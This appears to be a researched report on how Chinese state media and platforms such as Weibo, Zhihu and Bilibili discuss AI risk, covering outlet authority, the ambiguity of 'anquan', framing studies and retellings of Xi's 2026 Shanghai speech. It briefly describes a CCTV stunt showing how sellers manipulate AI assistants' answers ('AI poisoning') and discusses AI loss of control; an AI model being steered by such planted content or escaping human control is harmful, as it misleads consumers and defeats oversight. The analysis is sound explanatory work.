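# Chinese State Media and Online Public Discussion of AI Risk

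## Chinese news outlets, platforms and the words used for AI risk

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence does harm through the people who use it, its effects on work and society, or its own behaviour. People in China read and talk about it in two connected places. One is the press and television that the Communist Party and the state own and direct. The other is a few commercial platforms, chiefly WeChat, Weibo, Bilibili and Zhihu, which host discussion under state content rules. For years the subject interested mainly specialists. *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) dates the rise of technical and policy discussion in China to the first half of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared.

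### State media and their ranks

Xinhua is the national news agency. It belongs to the State Council, China's cabinet, and takes editorial direction from the Party's Central Propaganda Department. Most Chinese outlets print Xinhua's text on leaders' meetings and other sensitive political news instead of writing their own. People's Daily is the newspaper of the Central Committee, the body of senior officials that formally leads the Party between congresses. The Central Committee also publishes Qiushi, a twice-monthly theory journal that often opens with a speech by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary. CCTV, the state television broadcaster, has been part of China Media Group since 2018, which the Propaganda Department directs. Global Times belongs to the People's Daily group and publishes nationalist commentary on world affairs in Chinese and English.

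All five outlets answer to the Party, but who stands behind a particular text matters more than which outlet published it. Foreign readers can easily make the mistake of treating any sentence from any of them as "what Beijing thinks".

| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | How much it commits the Party |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech or Central Committee decision | Xi or the collective leadership | Sets the line; officials and editors repeat its wording |
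| Editorial that the newspaper signs with its own name (社论) | The paper as the voice of the Central Committee | Strongly; rare, mostly for major occasions |
| Staff commentary, including house pen names such as Zhong Sheng (钟声) | The paper's commentary writers | Explains and applies an existing line |
| Article by an invited expert | The author; the editors vouch only that the view is acceptable | Weakly; useful as a sign of what experts may argue |
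| Column on an outlet's website | Web editors and outside contributors | Very little, even on Qiushi's site |
| Global Times opinion | The paper's own editors | Least; louder than official policy and sometimes at odds with it |

People who read the Chinese press closely use this order as a working convention. It is not a published rule, and it has exceptions. For example, a minister's signed article has the authority of the minister's rank, whichever outlet publishes it.

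In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Party leaders set economic and social policy for about five years, adopted a decision with a short clause calling for oversight of AI safety. The clause carried the highest authority but gave almost no detail. Sheehan recounts that an official explainer then mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but left out the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss. An opinion article in People's Daily went further and called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. This article was the most explicit of the three texts, but it committed the leadership least. Quoting it alone would overstate official concern about extreme risks, while relying only on the explainer would miss that the Party's own newspaper had aired that concern.

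An outlet's rank also has little to do with how many people it reaches. Few people other than officials finish reading a speech in Qiushi, while a short clip on CCTV's Weibo account may reach millions, though it is not binding on anyone. State outlets run accounts on all the large platforms, where much of their audience sees them.

### The platforms

The user figures below come from the companies' third-quarter 2026 results. They overlap heavily, since one person may use all four services, and they measure slightly different things.

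WeChat, which Tencent owns, combines private messages, group chats, a feed that only a user's contacts see, and "public accounts" that send articles to subscribers. Yicai's *腾讯微信及WeChat合并月活账户数同比增长2%* (2026) gives 1.449 billion monthly active accounts at the end of September, including those on the version for users abroad. The format suits long articles that acquaintances forward to one another. People then argue about these articles in group chats that outside researchers cannot read.

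Weibo, the nearest Chinese equivalent of X, has short public posts, a feed and a list of trending topics. It had 551 million monthly and 254 million daily users in September, according to ifeng's *微博发布2026年Q3财报* (2026). *微博三季度总营收27.58亿元，日活跃用户达2.54亿* (杨, 2026) reports that the company has been pushing discussion of trending topics higher in the home feed. Weibo also runs "super topics", which are fan communities for entertainment, sport and games. These features reward fast reactions to the news, so AI danger tends to come up on Weibo when there is an incident, a celebrity or a quotable warning to react to.

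Bilibili is a video site with a young audience, where viewers' comments scroll across the picture at the moment they refer to. Yicai Global's *Bilibili Gains After Reporting Rise in Revenue, Profit and Record DAUs, MAUs* (2026) reports 394 million monthly and 123.5 million daily users, who spend an average of 121 minutes a day there. Caixin's *B站三季度盈利8亿元 CEO陈睿称很多B站用户不看短剧* (2026) reports that Bilibili's chief executive, Chen Rui, says its users are not looking for light "time-killing" material. His claim is partly a sales pitch to advertisers, but the site does host half-hour explainers, which can cover an idea such as superintelligence at length.

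Zhihu is a question-and-answer site where users write long replies and often state their profession to support them. Yicai's *知乎2026年Q3财报* (2026) reports an average of 14.1 million subscribing members a month and more than a billion pieces of content. The membership figure isn't comparable to Weibo's 551 million, because it counts only paying subscribers and many more people read Zhihu without paying. *知乎2026Q3实现营收6.59亿元* (杨, 2026) reports that long posts about AI rose 300 percent in a year. That count covers all AI topics, including coding tips, and the share about danger is unknown. Of the four formats, Zhihu's most favours worked-out arguments, but it also most over-represents engineers, students and other people who like to argue in writing.

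### Commercial technology outlets and self-media

Many Chinese readers get their news about foreign AI laboratories mainly from publishers outside state media. Specialist outlets such as Jiqizhixin (机器之心), QbitAI (量子位) and Xinzhiyuan (新智元), and business-technology sites such as Huxiu (虎嗅) and 36Kr, follow English-language papers, company blogs and posts on X, which is blocked in China. They turn these into Chinese articles, often within hours. Self-media (自媒体), which are accounts run by individuals or small firms, do the same with fewer staff and more opinion.

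The two groups are not clearly separated. In November 2026 the WeChat account 卫夕指北 (2026) went through Tencent's evening earnings call point by point in *小微日活3000万*, and by 10:15 the next morning Huxiu had republished the piece on its own site under a summary of key points. The piece quotes executives in Chinese, includes jokes in internet slang, and at one point cites an executive's words in English, "gross revenue", to point out that part of the reported figure might belong to outside model makers. Not every account is this careful. Most of these publishers depend on traffic and advertising, which rewards dramatic headlines. By the time a foreign scientist's warning reaches a Chinese reader this way, someone has chosen the quotation, translated it and added a tone, and a second editor may have changed the headline.

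### Anquan: safety or security

Chinese uses one word, anquan (安全), for both "safety" and "security". The words around it usually make clear which is meant. For example, food anquan is about poisoning, and national anquan is about enemies and subversion. But both meanings fit "artificial intelligence anquan", so the phrase alone is ambiguous.

The Third Plenum clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度, roughly "establish a supervision system for AI anquan", can be read in two ways. It could mean that the state should make sure AI systems do not fail, cause disasters or escape human control. It could also mean that the state should make sure AI does not help hostile forces, leak data or spread content that unsettles the country. The official English version uses "safety", but a translator's choice does not prove what the drafters meant.

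Sheehan looked instead at the clause's position in the decision. It is in a subsection on public security governance, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biological hazards, and immediately after a call to strengthen cybersecurity. The decision deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concludes from this that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. An expert interviewed by China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, also read the phrase as public safety rather than content safety. The first reading therefore fits this clause better, though it remains unclear which disasters the Party meant. But leaders had also for years repeated a phrase about keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan thinks that in that context they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology.

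The ambiguity has led to a dispute. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed an "AI anquan pledge", which the English text translates as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw a strong similarity between the pledge and international thinking on catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that ten of the seventeen had also contributed to a national standard, released three months after the pledge, that lists 31 "main safety and security risks" and puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top. This shows that the companies' use of anquan includes political control, but not that it excludes accidents, and the same list has entries in line with international standards. In official sentences about AI, it is sensible to leave anquan untranslated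 until the context makes its meaning clear. Some analysts simply write "safety/security".

### Four kinds of AI risk

Since anquan can cover nearly anything, it helps to sort Chinese statements by the harm they describe.

Misuse means that someone uses AI to help them do harm, as when a fraudster imitates a relative's face on a video call. Social harm can occur without anyone intending it, as when employers adopt a useful tool and jobs disappear, or when pupils stop thinking for themselves. Political disorder covers content and conduct that the Party regards as a threat to its rule or to public stability, such as rumours, forbidden topics and foreign influence on opinion. Loss of control (失控) means that an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct it. Extinction warnings are public statements that advanced AI could end humanity, and they are mostly based on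 the possibility of loss of control.

One official document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, contains all four. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, released it in September 2025, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines it. The framework foresees criminals training "malicious models" from open-source ones and terrorists gaining knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also predicts a significant fall in demand for traditional labour, and emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. It keeps the Party's long-standing attention to "information content risks" and calls for humans to hold final decision-making authority, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

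The framework covers nearly thirty risks and is not binding, so a risk's presence on the list is weak evidence of its priority. Binding rules are better evidence, and Sheehan and Singer judge that control of politically sensitive content has driven those more than anything else. An article that two Chinese academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, wrote after ChatGPT's release gives some sense of how much the list has grown. Arcesati and Creemers discuss it in *Chinese Assessments of AI*. In Creemers's summary, the pair worried about influence on public opinion, leaks of government data, military uses, a lower threshold for crime, and mass unemployment. The summary does not mention loss of control. Huang and Yao also feared that China would fall behind the United States and end up among the AI "have-nots". This fear fits none of the four kinds, but many Chinese authors count it as a security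 risk in its own right.

The kinds of risk also overlap. A fake video of an official, for example, is both misuse and political disorder. In the framework's English version, "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons of mass destruction refers to terrorists using a chatbot, not to AI disobeying people. Counting how often "loss of control" appears in Chinese documents therefore overstates the concern about disobedient AI.

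### Published speech and private belief

A Weibo post is evidence of what someone was willing to publish and the platform left up. It is weaker evidence of what that person thinks, and weaker still of what people who never post think. State media coverage is even more indirect evidence of public opinion, since editors publish what the Party wants the public to hear.

In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026), a human rights researcher, warns against taking such acceptance at face value because the Chinese authorities delete critical posts and have dismantled the independent groups that might turn private worry into public pressure. According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, the enthusiasm seems real, but the rush to adopt AI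 among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s may come from fear of being left behind, which looks the same as optimism from outside.

Neither argument establishes that the Chinese public secretly dislikes AI. Censorship hides agreement among critics, but most people may still be sincerely pleased with the technology. The arguments do affect how much silence counts as evidence, which depends on the subject. Wang notes that people can complain publicly about scams and lost jobs, especially when they frame the complaint as responsible governance, while criticism of state surveillance brings reprisals. The scarcity of posts against facial recognition therefore tells us little about how many people object to it. The many posts about lost jobs are better evidence of public concern, and Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, finds the same fear among ordinary people,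 policy advisers and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. Sheehan adds that the Party has begun to worry about the public's fear, which gives it a motive to restrict what people may say about jobs as well.

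## How Xinhua, People's Daily and CCTV present AI

Most AI stories in the main state outlets frame AI as a source of economic development, a security matter, a measure of national strength, or some combination of these. A frame is the choice of what a story is about, who is responsible and what should be done. The three frames often appear together, as they did in coverage of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Xi Jinping opened in July 2026.

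### Development, security and national strength

State media coverage of AI usually starts with development. Xinhua (2026) covered the World AI Conference in a long feature, which a newspaper on the National Bureau of Statistics' website carried on 22 July. One section is headed "AI is the new engine of world economic growth". The reporters write that in three years embodied AI, meaning AI that runs robots and other machines, has gone from showing off its looks to finding practical uses. Their evidence is weak because they compare the number of humanoid robot models at the 2024 conference (25) with the number of companies at this year's (more than 200). A Xinhua photograph published on 19 July, *2026世界人工智能大会机器人亮点纷呈* (2026), shows visitors watching a robot tea ceremony. According to the caption, China may make more than 100,000 humanoid robots this year.

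People's Daily (2026) applied the development frame to schools in a commentary of 28 August. The commentator reports parents' and teachers' worries that children copy AI's answers and grow lazy, and that heavy use of devices may stunt their empathy. But the commentator regards AI in education as an irresistible trend, sees the only open question as how to use it well, and advises letting AI free up teaching without replacing teachers. A month earlier, in the paper's overseas edition, Wang Meihua (2026) was gloomier, writing in *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* that taking conclusions from AI is like eating bread that someone else has chewed.

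*Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), the 20 July edition of CCTV's Topics in Focus, introduced Xi's speech as a reflection on AI's "immense opportunities and governance challenges".

CCTV's most vivid use of the security frame came on 15 March 2026, in its annual live prime-time consumer-rights gala. According to China Media Project, an industry insider working at CCTV's request used commercially available software to promote a nonexistent "Apollo-9" smartwatch. The stunt showed how sellers can manipulate the answers AI assistants give consumers, a practice that state media have begun to call "AI poisoning". Two days later, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reported warnings from regulators and experts. This coverage presents dishonest marketers as the culprits and AI systems as among the things they damage, and reports on face-swap fraud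 assign blame and harm in much the same way.

People's Daily and Xinhua are more reassuring about security. On 17 August, the People's Daily front page carried two matching columns about AI. The left one described Xi's wish for "beneficial, safe, and equitable" AI development at home, and the right one described sharing the technology with poorer countries. China Media Project reads the left column as the leadership's guarantee that AI will not endanger readers. Like that column, Xinhua's conference feature implies that someone competent is already in charge when it compares AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily.

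State media present national strength in two ways, one combative and one generous. In the combative version, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026), published on 25 June, accuses some American institutions, technology companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry, even though the two governments had agreed in May to hold talks on AI. The generous version presents China as a supplier of rules and help to the rest of the world. Xinhua's *Working together to advance AI for the positive* (2026), published on 23 July, collects foreign praise for China's part in AI governance, and CCTV's programme credits Xi with setting out China's "propositions and solutions". Xue and Chen's *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (2026), published on the People's Daily theory page on 20 August, makes a scholarly case for the same role.

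If the outlets present governing AI well as a national achievement, editors can publish a good deal about AI's dangers without the coverage becoming negative, because they can use each danger to describe China's response. More mentions of risk in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that the outlets have become more worried.

### What researchers have counted

Individual items show that a frame exists but not how common it is. The best-known count, now mainly of historical interest, is by Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, who collected 140,000 articles about AI published between 2015 and 2018 on People's Daily Online and in WeChat public accounts. They expected WeChat authors to challenge the official story.

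They combined close reading with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and estimates each topic's share of an article. An article's shares add up to 1. The researchers then grouped related topics into broader frames and added their shares. An article with 0.3 on investment and 0.2 on start-ups, for example, would count as 0.5 economic. To measure tone, they divided the number of positive words by the number of negative words plus one, which avoids division by zero. Twelve positive words and two negative ones would give a score of 4.

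The two sets were surprisingly similar. Government agencies and technology companies dominated both, and the coverage focused mainly on AI's economic potential, with a strongly positive tone and little critical debate. On People's Daily Online, the researchers found no prevalent topic that they could class as social or ethical. Ji, Kuai and Zamith (2024), in *Scrutinizing Algorithms*, still cite the work for its finding that state and industry voices dominate.

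The study can't show that ordinary WeChat users agreed with the Party's newspaper. Its WeChat material consists of public-account articles, most of which look like news stories or long blog posts, and leaves out group chats. The similarity could come from agreement, from content rules or from both kinds of publisher rewriting the same company announcements. A ratio of positive to negative words also misses sarcasm, and all of the articles predate the public debate about ChatGPT by at least four years.

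Another older study, *On the use of pride, hope and fear* (van Noort, 2022), examined emotions in 50 English-language videos from CGTN, the state's international broadcaster, posted between 2016 and March 2021. Van Noort searched CGTN's YouTube channel for "Artificial Intelligence", using a public computer and a new email account, and took the first 50 results. The method was interpretive, so the study gives no figures for how often each emotion appeared. Van Noort reports that the pattern was clear after 30 videos and that the other 20 confirmed it.

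The videos used hope to present China as a late starter that was catching up with the United States. They expressed pride by listing achievements, from smart rubbish bins to bullet trains, and by making comparisons that showed China level with or ahead of the United States. One video cited an American think tank's finding that 32 percent of Chinese businesses used AI, against 22 percent in the United States. The videos used fear in two different ways. Presenters attributed it to Americans, with one host asking whether the US was "suddenly losing confidence in itself", and dismissed the idea of a Chinese threat. They also let guests discuss risks to jobs and privacy in China, though on privacy the videos stressed that face recognition improves security by helping to find missing people and catch criminals.

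Loss of control hardly appears in van Noort's account. In one video an entrepreneur mentions people who believe that AI "will get out of control", but then treats this as the old fear that new machines destroy jobs. Job loss is a different risk and an easier one to answer, since the entrepreneur could add that people had always moved on to new work. These videos were for foreigners, on a site that China blocks, so they are evidence of how the state wanted to look abroad, and only indirectly of what CCTV's viewers in China saw.

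Newer counts exist, although they cover different outlets. Chen, Chen and Lu (2025), in *Buzz Across Borders*, compared news about ChatGPT in the year after its release in November 2022. The Chinese side came from media accounts on Weibo and the English side from national news outlets around the world. A topic model with keywords chosen in advance gave these shares:

| Main topic | Chinese news (22,635 items) | English-language news (58,360 items) |
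|---|---|---|
| Chinese technology companies | 18.5% | 14.9% |
| US technology companies | 17.4% | 14.6% |
| Ethical and legal concerns | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Financial effects | 11.1% | 13.8% |
| Education | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Regulation | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| Other | 19.1% | 14.1% |

The differences are all statistically significant, but with samples this large even small ones would be. The gap on concerns is only two percentage points, so Chinese news does not appear to be nearly silent about AI's problems. The clearer contrast is that Chinese outlets wrote more about companies and less about classrooms. Chen and colleagues suggest this was partly because few people in China could use ChatGPT.

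The table contains little about state media, however. During the most intense two weeks, from 27 January to 9 February 2023, the financial news app Cailian Press posted the most items (80), and no Party or central outlet was in the top ten. So commercial publishers played a large part in the excitement over ChatGPT.

In *The representation of artificial intelligence in China's regional media*, Smirnova, Ilchenko and Ju (2026) come closer to official coverage by analysing 343 items from two regional newspapers in 2024. They looked for distinctive words and words that regularly occur together, then read 49 items closely. Dazhong Daily, in the industrial province of Shandong, presented AI mainly as a tool for modernising factories and carrying out government policy. Yangcheng Evening News, in Guangdong, wrote more about world technology trends and markets. Both newspapers presented AI mainly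 in terms of development, but each adapted this framing to its local economy.

None of these studies counts the three frames in 2025 or 2026 coverage by Xinhua, People's Daily and CCTV. It is reasonable to infer from the dated items and the older counts that development is still the leading frame there, but nobody has measured this.

### The argument that AI is a tool of production

The development frame also has a theory behind it. In June 2026 Hongqi Wengao (红旗文稿), a theory magazine from the publishers of Qiushi, invited three scholars to discuss AI. Their essays appear together as Qiushi's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), roughly "The stronger AI gets, what do we need more of?" Yang Jianlei, a computer science professor at Beihang University in Beijing, wrote the first. Because he wrote as an invited expert, the Party is only weakly committed to his views.

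Yang begins with two popular mistakes, panicking that machines will replace people and blindly trusting algorithms to solve everything. He thinks both come from treating AI as a subject with a mind of its own, and that both could lead the country into strategic errors. He describes AI as a system in which algorithms supply the model's structure, computing power runs it and data provide its experience. The system compresses huge amounts of information, finds regularities and uses them to predict. In his view, it is not "digital life", because it imitates intelligent behaviour but has no consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility.

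Yang then turns to historical materialism, Marx's theory of history, which explains societies largely through their productive forces (the labour, tools and skills people use to make things). He writes that tools are the objective measure of how far those forces have developed. He classes AI as a new "tool of production" because it embodies past human labour and extends human intellect. In his view, its purpose is to free people from heavy, dull and dangerous work, not to replace them as the ones who act and decide.

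This is sensible, because it discourages people from treating a chatbot as a person and keeps responsibility with those who build and use the system. But it does not address the worry about loss of control, which doesn't depend on AI being alive. To escape human control, a system needs only a goal, the means to act and some way around the people who try to stop it. Even a faulty trading program, which has no inner life, can lose a fortune before anyone switches it off.

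Yang writes that machines are turning from tools that passively carry out orders into "active collaborating agents" that perceive and decide, and he expects robots to plan and complete complex tasks in the physical world. As machines decide more for themselves, calling them tools becomes a weaker reason to think people can correct them. Knowing what AI is meant to do doesn't settle this either, because a machine can behave in ways its makers never intended. Yang calls for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", but he doesn't say what the monitors should look for or who could shut down a system that many factories had come to depend on.

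The second essay, by Wang Xiaowei, comes closer to the problem. It draws on Marx's view that machines reshape society and can come to dominate the people who work with them when used as instruments of capital. In this theory, workers lose control to the machines' owners, and Wang proposes returning control of technology to the producers and society as a whole. Changing the owners would not help if the system did not follow instructions. A Marxist could reply that companies take reckless risks because they compete for profit, so public control would remove the main motive. The argument has some merit, but governments also rush when they compete with one another, and Yang describes the next five years as a critical window for reshaping the world's technology industry.

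### Why coverage leans positive

State media present AI this way partly because they are instructed to. In the 2017 national AI plan, which van Noort quotes, the government told traditional and new media to provide "timely publicity of new progress in AI". State media also face a broader demand for "positive energy" (正能量), the official term for uplifting content that supports the Party's aims. China Media Project (2026) traces the slogan's rise to 2013, when Xi was cracking down on independent commentators with large social media followings.

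State media linked the slogan "positive energy" to AI around the time of the 2026 Internet Media Forum. The CAC, the internet regulator, co-organised the forum in Zhengzhou on 28 and 29 March, and its title included "Positive Energy Production and Dissemination". Participants from state media, along with Weibo's executive editor-in-chief, discussed how official and corporate messages could spread further by seeming more human. The next day, a People's Daily Online commentary suggested that AI could help in "adding warmth" to positive energy. China Media Project found no sign of concern about AI in the commentary.

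State outlets therefore use and promote the technology they report on. An editor who has just announced an AI studio has their own reasons to run positive stories about AI. However, the forum was about news production in general, and it is not evidence of a ban on reporting AI's risks.

For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese journalists between February and September 2024, eight of them at national outlets. One, at a local branch of a national news agency, said that because AI is a new productive force, "we are inclined to view the developments brought by AI positively". A municipal newspaper journalist said that the news media do not lie but selectively tell the truth. Others said they covered AI mainly when there was a summit, a product launch, a case of misuse or a new regulation. Several of these occasions come with an official or corporate message.

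One journalist in national television's new-media operation had heard some experts at forums say that AI was far from being a threat and others say that safety rules were urgent. The journalist could not tell who was right and said "we might choose not to showcase all these varied voices", adding that a very radical view might be unsuitable for news. This habit can affect coverage of AI risk even without a censor's intervention. Experts disagree about loss of control more than about fraud or privacy, so a newsroom that avoids unsettled disputes will leave out loss of control more often.

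Kuai's interviewees denied that their coverage was hype, calling it balanced and saying AI deserved the attention. They may have been describing their own work favorably, as people tend to do, or giving the answers their employers expected, but they may also have sincerely believed in the technology.

### Criticism of hype and of companies

Officials sometimes tell the media to temper their enthusiasm for AI. In mid-2024 a trade newspaper whose publisher is directly under the Central Propaganda Department reminded newsrooms that AI-generated content was "in its infancy". It urged them to "avoid blindly following trends" and pointed to outlets that had launched big AI projects and then stalled. China Media Project gives the example of CCTV, which promised 26 episodes of an AI-generated series in February 2024 and stopped after six. In July 2024, Xinhua cited deals at the Shanghai conference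 as proof of "innovative vitality", while a reviewer for the private site 36Kr saw nothing new there.

In the Hongqi Wengao essay, Yang also attacks "large-model worship", by which he means chasing ever bigger models while resources sit idle and projects duplicate one another. He admits that China still depends on others for advanced training chips and that most of the core theoretical breakthroughs came from the West.

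But when these outlets criticize AI hype, they object to waste and exaggeration rather than danger, and they want to make the national plan work better. Their criticism may even make loss of control seem more remote, because a technology in its infancy does not sound like one that could escape human control.

Officials also mention AI's risks at media events. In May 2026 the Propaganda Department held its own forum on AI and the media in Shenzhen. According to *Media urged to embrace AI* (Cao, 2026), the department's deputy head, Mo Gaoyi, listed deepfakes, data poisoning, opaque algorithms, privacy breaches and cyberattacks. These are mostly things that people do with AI or to it. Mo still called adopting AI an "inevitable choice" for mainstream media and asked them to publicise China's proposals for governing it.

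The most critical reporting comes from outside the three outlets. Ji and colleagues analysed 23 investigations of algorithms and AI that circulated widely on WeChat between 2019 and 2023, about half of them from traditional news organisations. They selected the investigations deliberately, so the sample illustrates critical reporting but doesn't measure how common it is. The journalists strongly criticised platform companies but portrayed the state as a protector and responsible steward. *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*, a summary of the work by one of the researchers in Sixth Tone, describes a People Magazine report on food-delivery riders who risked their lives to meet an algorithm's deadlines. After the report spread, two large companies promised to change their apps. The researcher adds that such investigations are more likely to get results when they fit what regulators already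 want to do.

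## How the slogan "coordinate development and security" reaches the public

Editors who celebrate AI and ministers who warn about it use the same slogan, 统筹发展和安全 ("coordinate development and security"), which means that growth and protection from danger must advance together. Xi Jinping was using it years before ChatGPT appeared, and at first it had nothing to do with AI.

### From security doctrine to AI policy

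The idea comes from Xi's "overall national security outlook" (总体国家安全观), a doctrine he presented to the new Central National Security Commission in April 2014. It extends national security beyond armies and spies to the economy, culture, society, technology and other fields, and it treats political security, chiefly the Party's hold on power, as the basis of all the other kinds. Xi told the commission that development is the foundation of security and security is the condition for development. The slogan had its present wording by the Party congress of 2017, where Xi's report called it a major principle of governing.

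Xi brought the pairing of development and security into internet policy in 2016, when he told a cybersecurity meeting that the two should advance together. China Cyberspace's *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), a review in the CAC's magazine, describes that meeting and later steps on AI. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, to study and prevent AI's potential risks and to keep the technology "safe, reliable and controllable". In November 2021 the Politburo discussed a five-year national security strategy and listed AI, along with biological, network and data security, as a field the state had to govern better.

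In 2023 a second wording, 发展和安全并重 ("give equal weight to development and security"), became common in AI policy. It is a stated principle of that year's interim rules on generative AI and appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced that October. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) renders it in English as "equal emphasis on development and security". "Equal weight" sounds like a firmer promise than "coordinate", which leaves leaders free to favour one side for a while. In practice officials use the two wordings almost interchangeably, and neither gives regulators a rule for cases where development and security conflict.

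At another Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, an opinion article by Zhang in Global Times, restates this as a "double-edged sword" and lists risks from biased algorithms and leaked data to lost jobs and "even" (乃至) technology out of control. At the session, Xi also called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. He repeated these three items to the Politburo in early 2026, this time to deal with "technology out of control, ethical lapses and data abuse". An essay in Hongqi Wengao by Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist, repeats Xi's three recommendations.

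The formula now covers the whole economy. In October 2025 the Central Committee made it one of the principles that development must follow during the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. 未来网's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线* (2026) notes that the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, also pairs the two goals in a new Article 20 on AI security and development. In June 2026 a theory article in People's Daily called AI a "key variable" in national security and supported this with Xi's sentence from 2018.

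### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference with a speech built around four questions. In the official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he asks how people can get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up with ethical challenges, and how everyone can benefit from AI while the divide keeps widening. Wang Meihua took the title of that gloomy article in the overseas edition of People's Daily from the third question.

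Xi then proposed that countries keep AI development open and share its benefits, strengthen their awareness of risk, protect the diversity of civilisations, and improve global governance, with help for poorer countries. In the proposal on risk, the most relevant one here, he called AI a "trusted tool", asked for laws and the three systems from the Politburo sessions, and said that AI must always remain under human control. In the same paragraph he objected to governments that define national security too broadly or put their own security above that of others. This objection concerns American export controls more than AI escaping human control, though Xi did not name the United States.

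Later in the speech, Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and security, and that it wants AI, "this fine steed", to run both fast and steadily. This was the speech's most widely repeated line, and the horse in Xinhua's conference feature came from it. The Chinese word is 千里马, a horse that can cover a thousand li, or about 500 kilometres, in a day. Pupils know it from a classical essay they read at school.

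In Xinhua's Chinese text, Xi says that China "always" gives development and security equal weight (始终坚持发展和安全并重). In the English version, he says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The translators had an exact English equivalent from 2023 but did not use it. Foreign readers therefore see a commitment to safety without the equal emphasis on development.

### What the retellings kept and dropped

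Xinhua published the full Chinese speech at 12:52 that day and its first short comment at 18:12. Other versions soon followed, and three elements are easy to trace through them.

| Text | Four questions | Fine horse | AI escaping human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech, 17 July | All four | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Xinhua comment, 17 July | Mentioned, not quoted | Yes | Yes |
| Xinhua explainer, 18 July | All four | Yes, plus a wild horse | Yes |
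| CCTV commentary, 18 July | Mentioned, not quoted | No | Yes |
| Qiushi website, 19 July | No | Yes | No |
| Text with Xinhua's short video, 19 July | No | Yes | No |
| Xinhua review, 19 July | Two echoed | Yes | Yes |
| People's Daily explainer, 7 September | No | Yes, plus a wild horse | Yes |

The CCTV commentary appeared on Tencent's news site on the evening of 18 July, and People's Daily Online reposted it two days later. It described both the dangers and the foreign culprit more concretely than Xi had. Xi had spoken only of "inherent and secondary" risks, while CCTV's commentator gave the examples of biased algorithms, deepfakes and autonomous systems that run out of control. The commentator also returned to the older verb, "coordinate", and turned Xi's general objection about national security into a complaint that "certain countries" were using it to justify technology blockades.

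A commentator on the Qiushi website gave the simplest version of the slogan. Running fast means home-grown innovation, strong industry and many uses, while running steadily means putting people first. The dangers the commentator lists are unfair algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data. "Stability without speed is stagnation," the commentator writes, and speed without stability is a gamble. The commentary summarizes the official position well, and it omits both of Xi's references to AI escaping human control. It also replaces his four open questions with one, about where technology should go and how innovation can proceed steadily, and presents Xi as having already answered it.

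Nobody seems to have forbidden the subject. Eleven hours later, Xinhua used "always under human control" as a subheading and added that safeguards were not meant to shackle AI. Several other sentences in the Xinhua review match the Qiushi commentary almost word for word, including one about information bubbles and one about technical barriers. Either one newsroom borrowed from the other or both worked from the same material. A reader of both would have seen two outlets agreeing, but they hardly count as independent opinions.

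Xinhua's video appeared even on the armed forces' news site. The two paragraphs below it repeat the speech's phrase "equal weight" and its image of a horse, but leave out its questions and its mentions of monitoring systems and human control. The text is faithful to the speech, but viewers learn almost nothing from it about what might go wrong.

By September, People's Daily was explaining the metaphor at length. Its article, like the Xinhua explainer of 18 July, says that a fine horse without reins may become a wild one that people cannot ride. But it also makes Yang's point that AI has no consciousness, and concludes that the risk depends on who uses AI, how, and for what purpose. That conclusion doesn't fit the metaphor, since a rider with the best intentions can still lose control of a horse.

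### Schools, local news and security campaigns

China promotes this kind of message every year on National Security Education Day, 15 April. The National Security Law of 2015 established the day on the anniversary of Xi's 2014 speech, and schools, universities and workplaces mark it with lessons, posters and quizzes. In 2026 it fell three months before the Shanghai conference, so it could not include the four questions or the horse. But the slogan already existed, and the lessons teach the wider doctrine it comes from.

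Cybersecurity Publicity Week followed the speech, running from 14 to 20 September with the theme "security for the intelligent age". 未来网's commentator describes forums and a new version of the AI safety governance framework for professionals, and "cybersecurity clinics", digital doubles of visitors, performances and drone shows for everyone else. A campus day and a youth day taught young people to recognise online risks and resist harmful content. By the time it reaches the public, security has mostly become advice about how to behave online. The commentator does not mention the horse or the four questions, or use the slogan.

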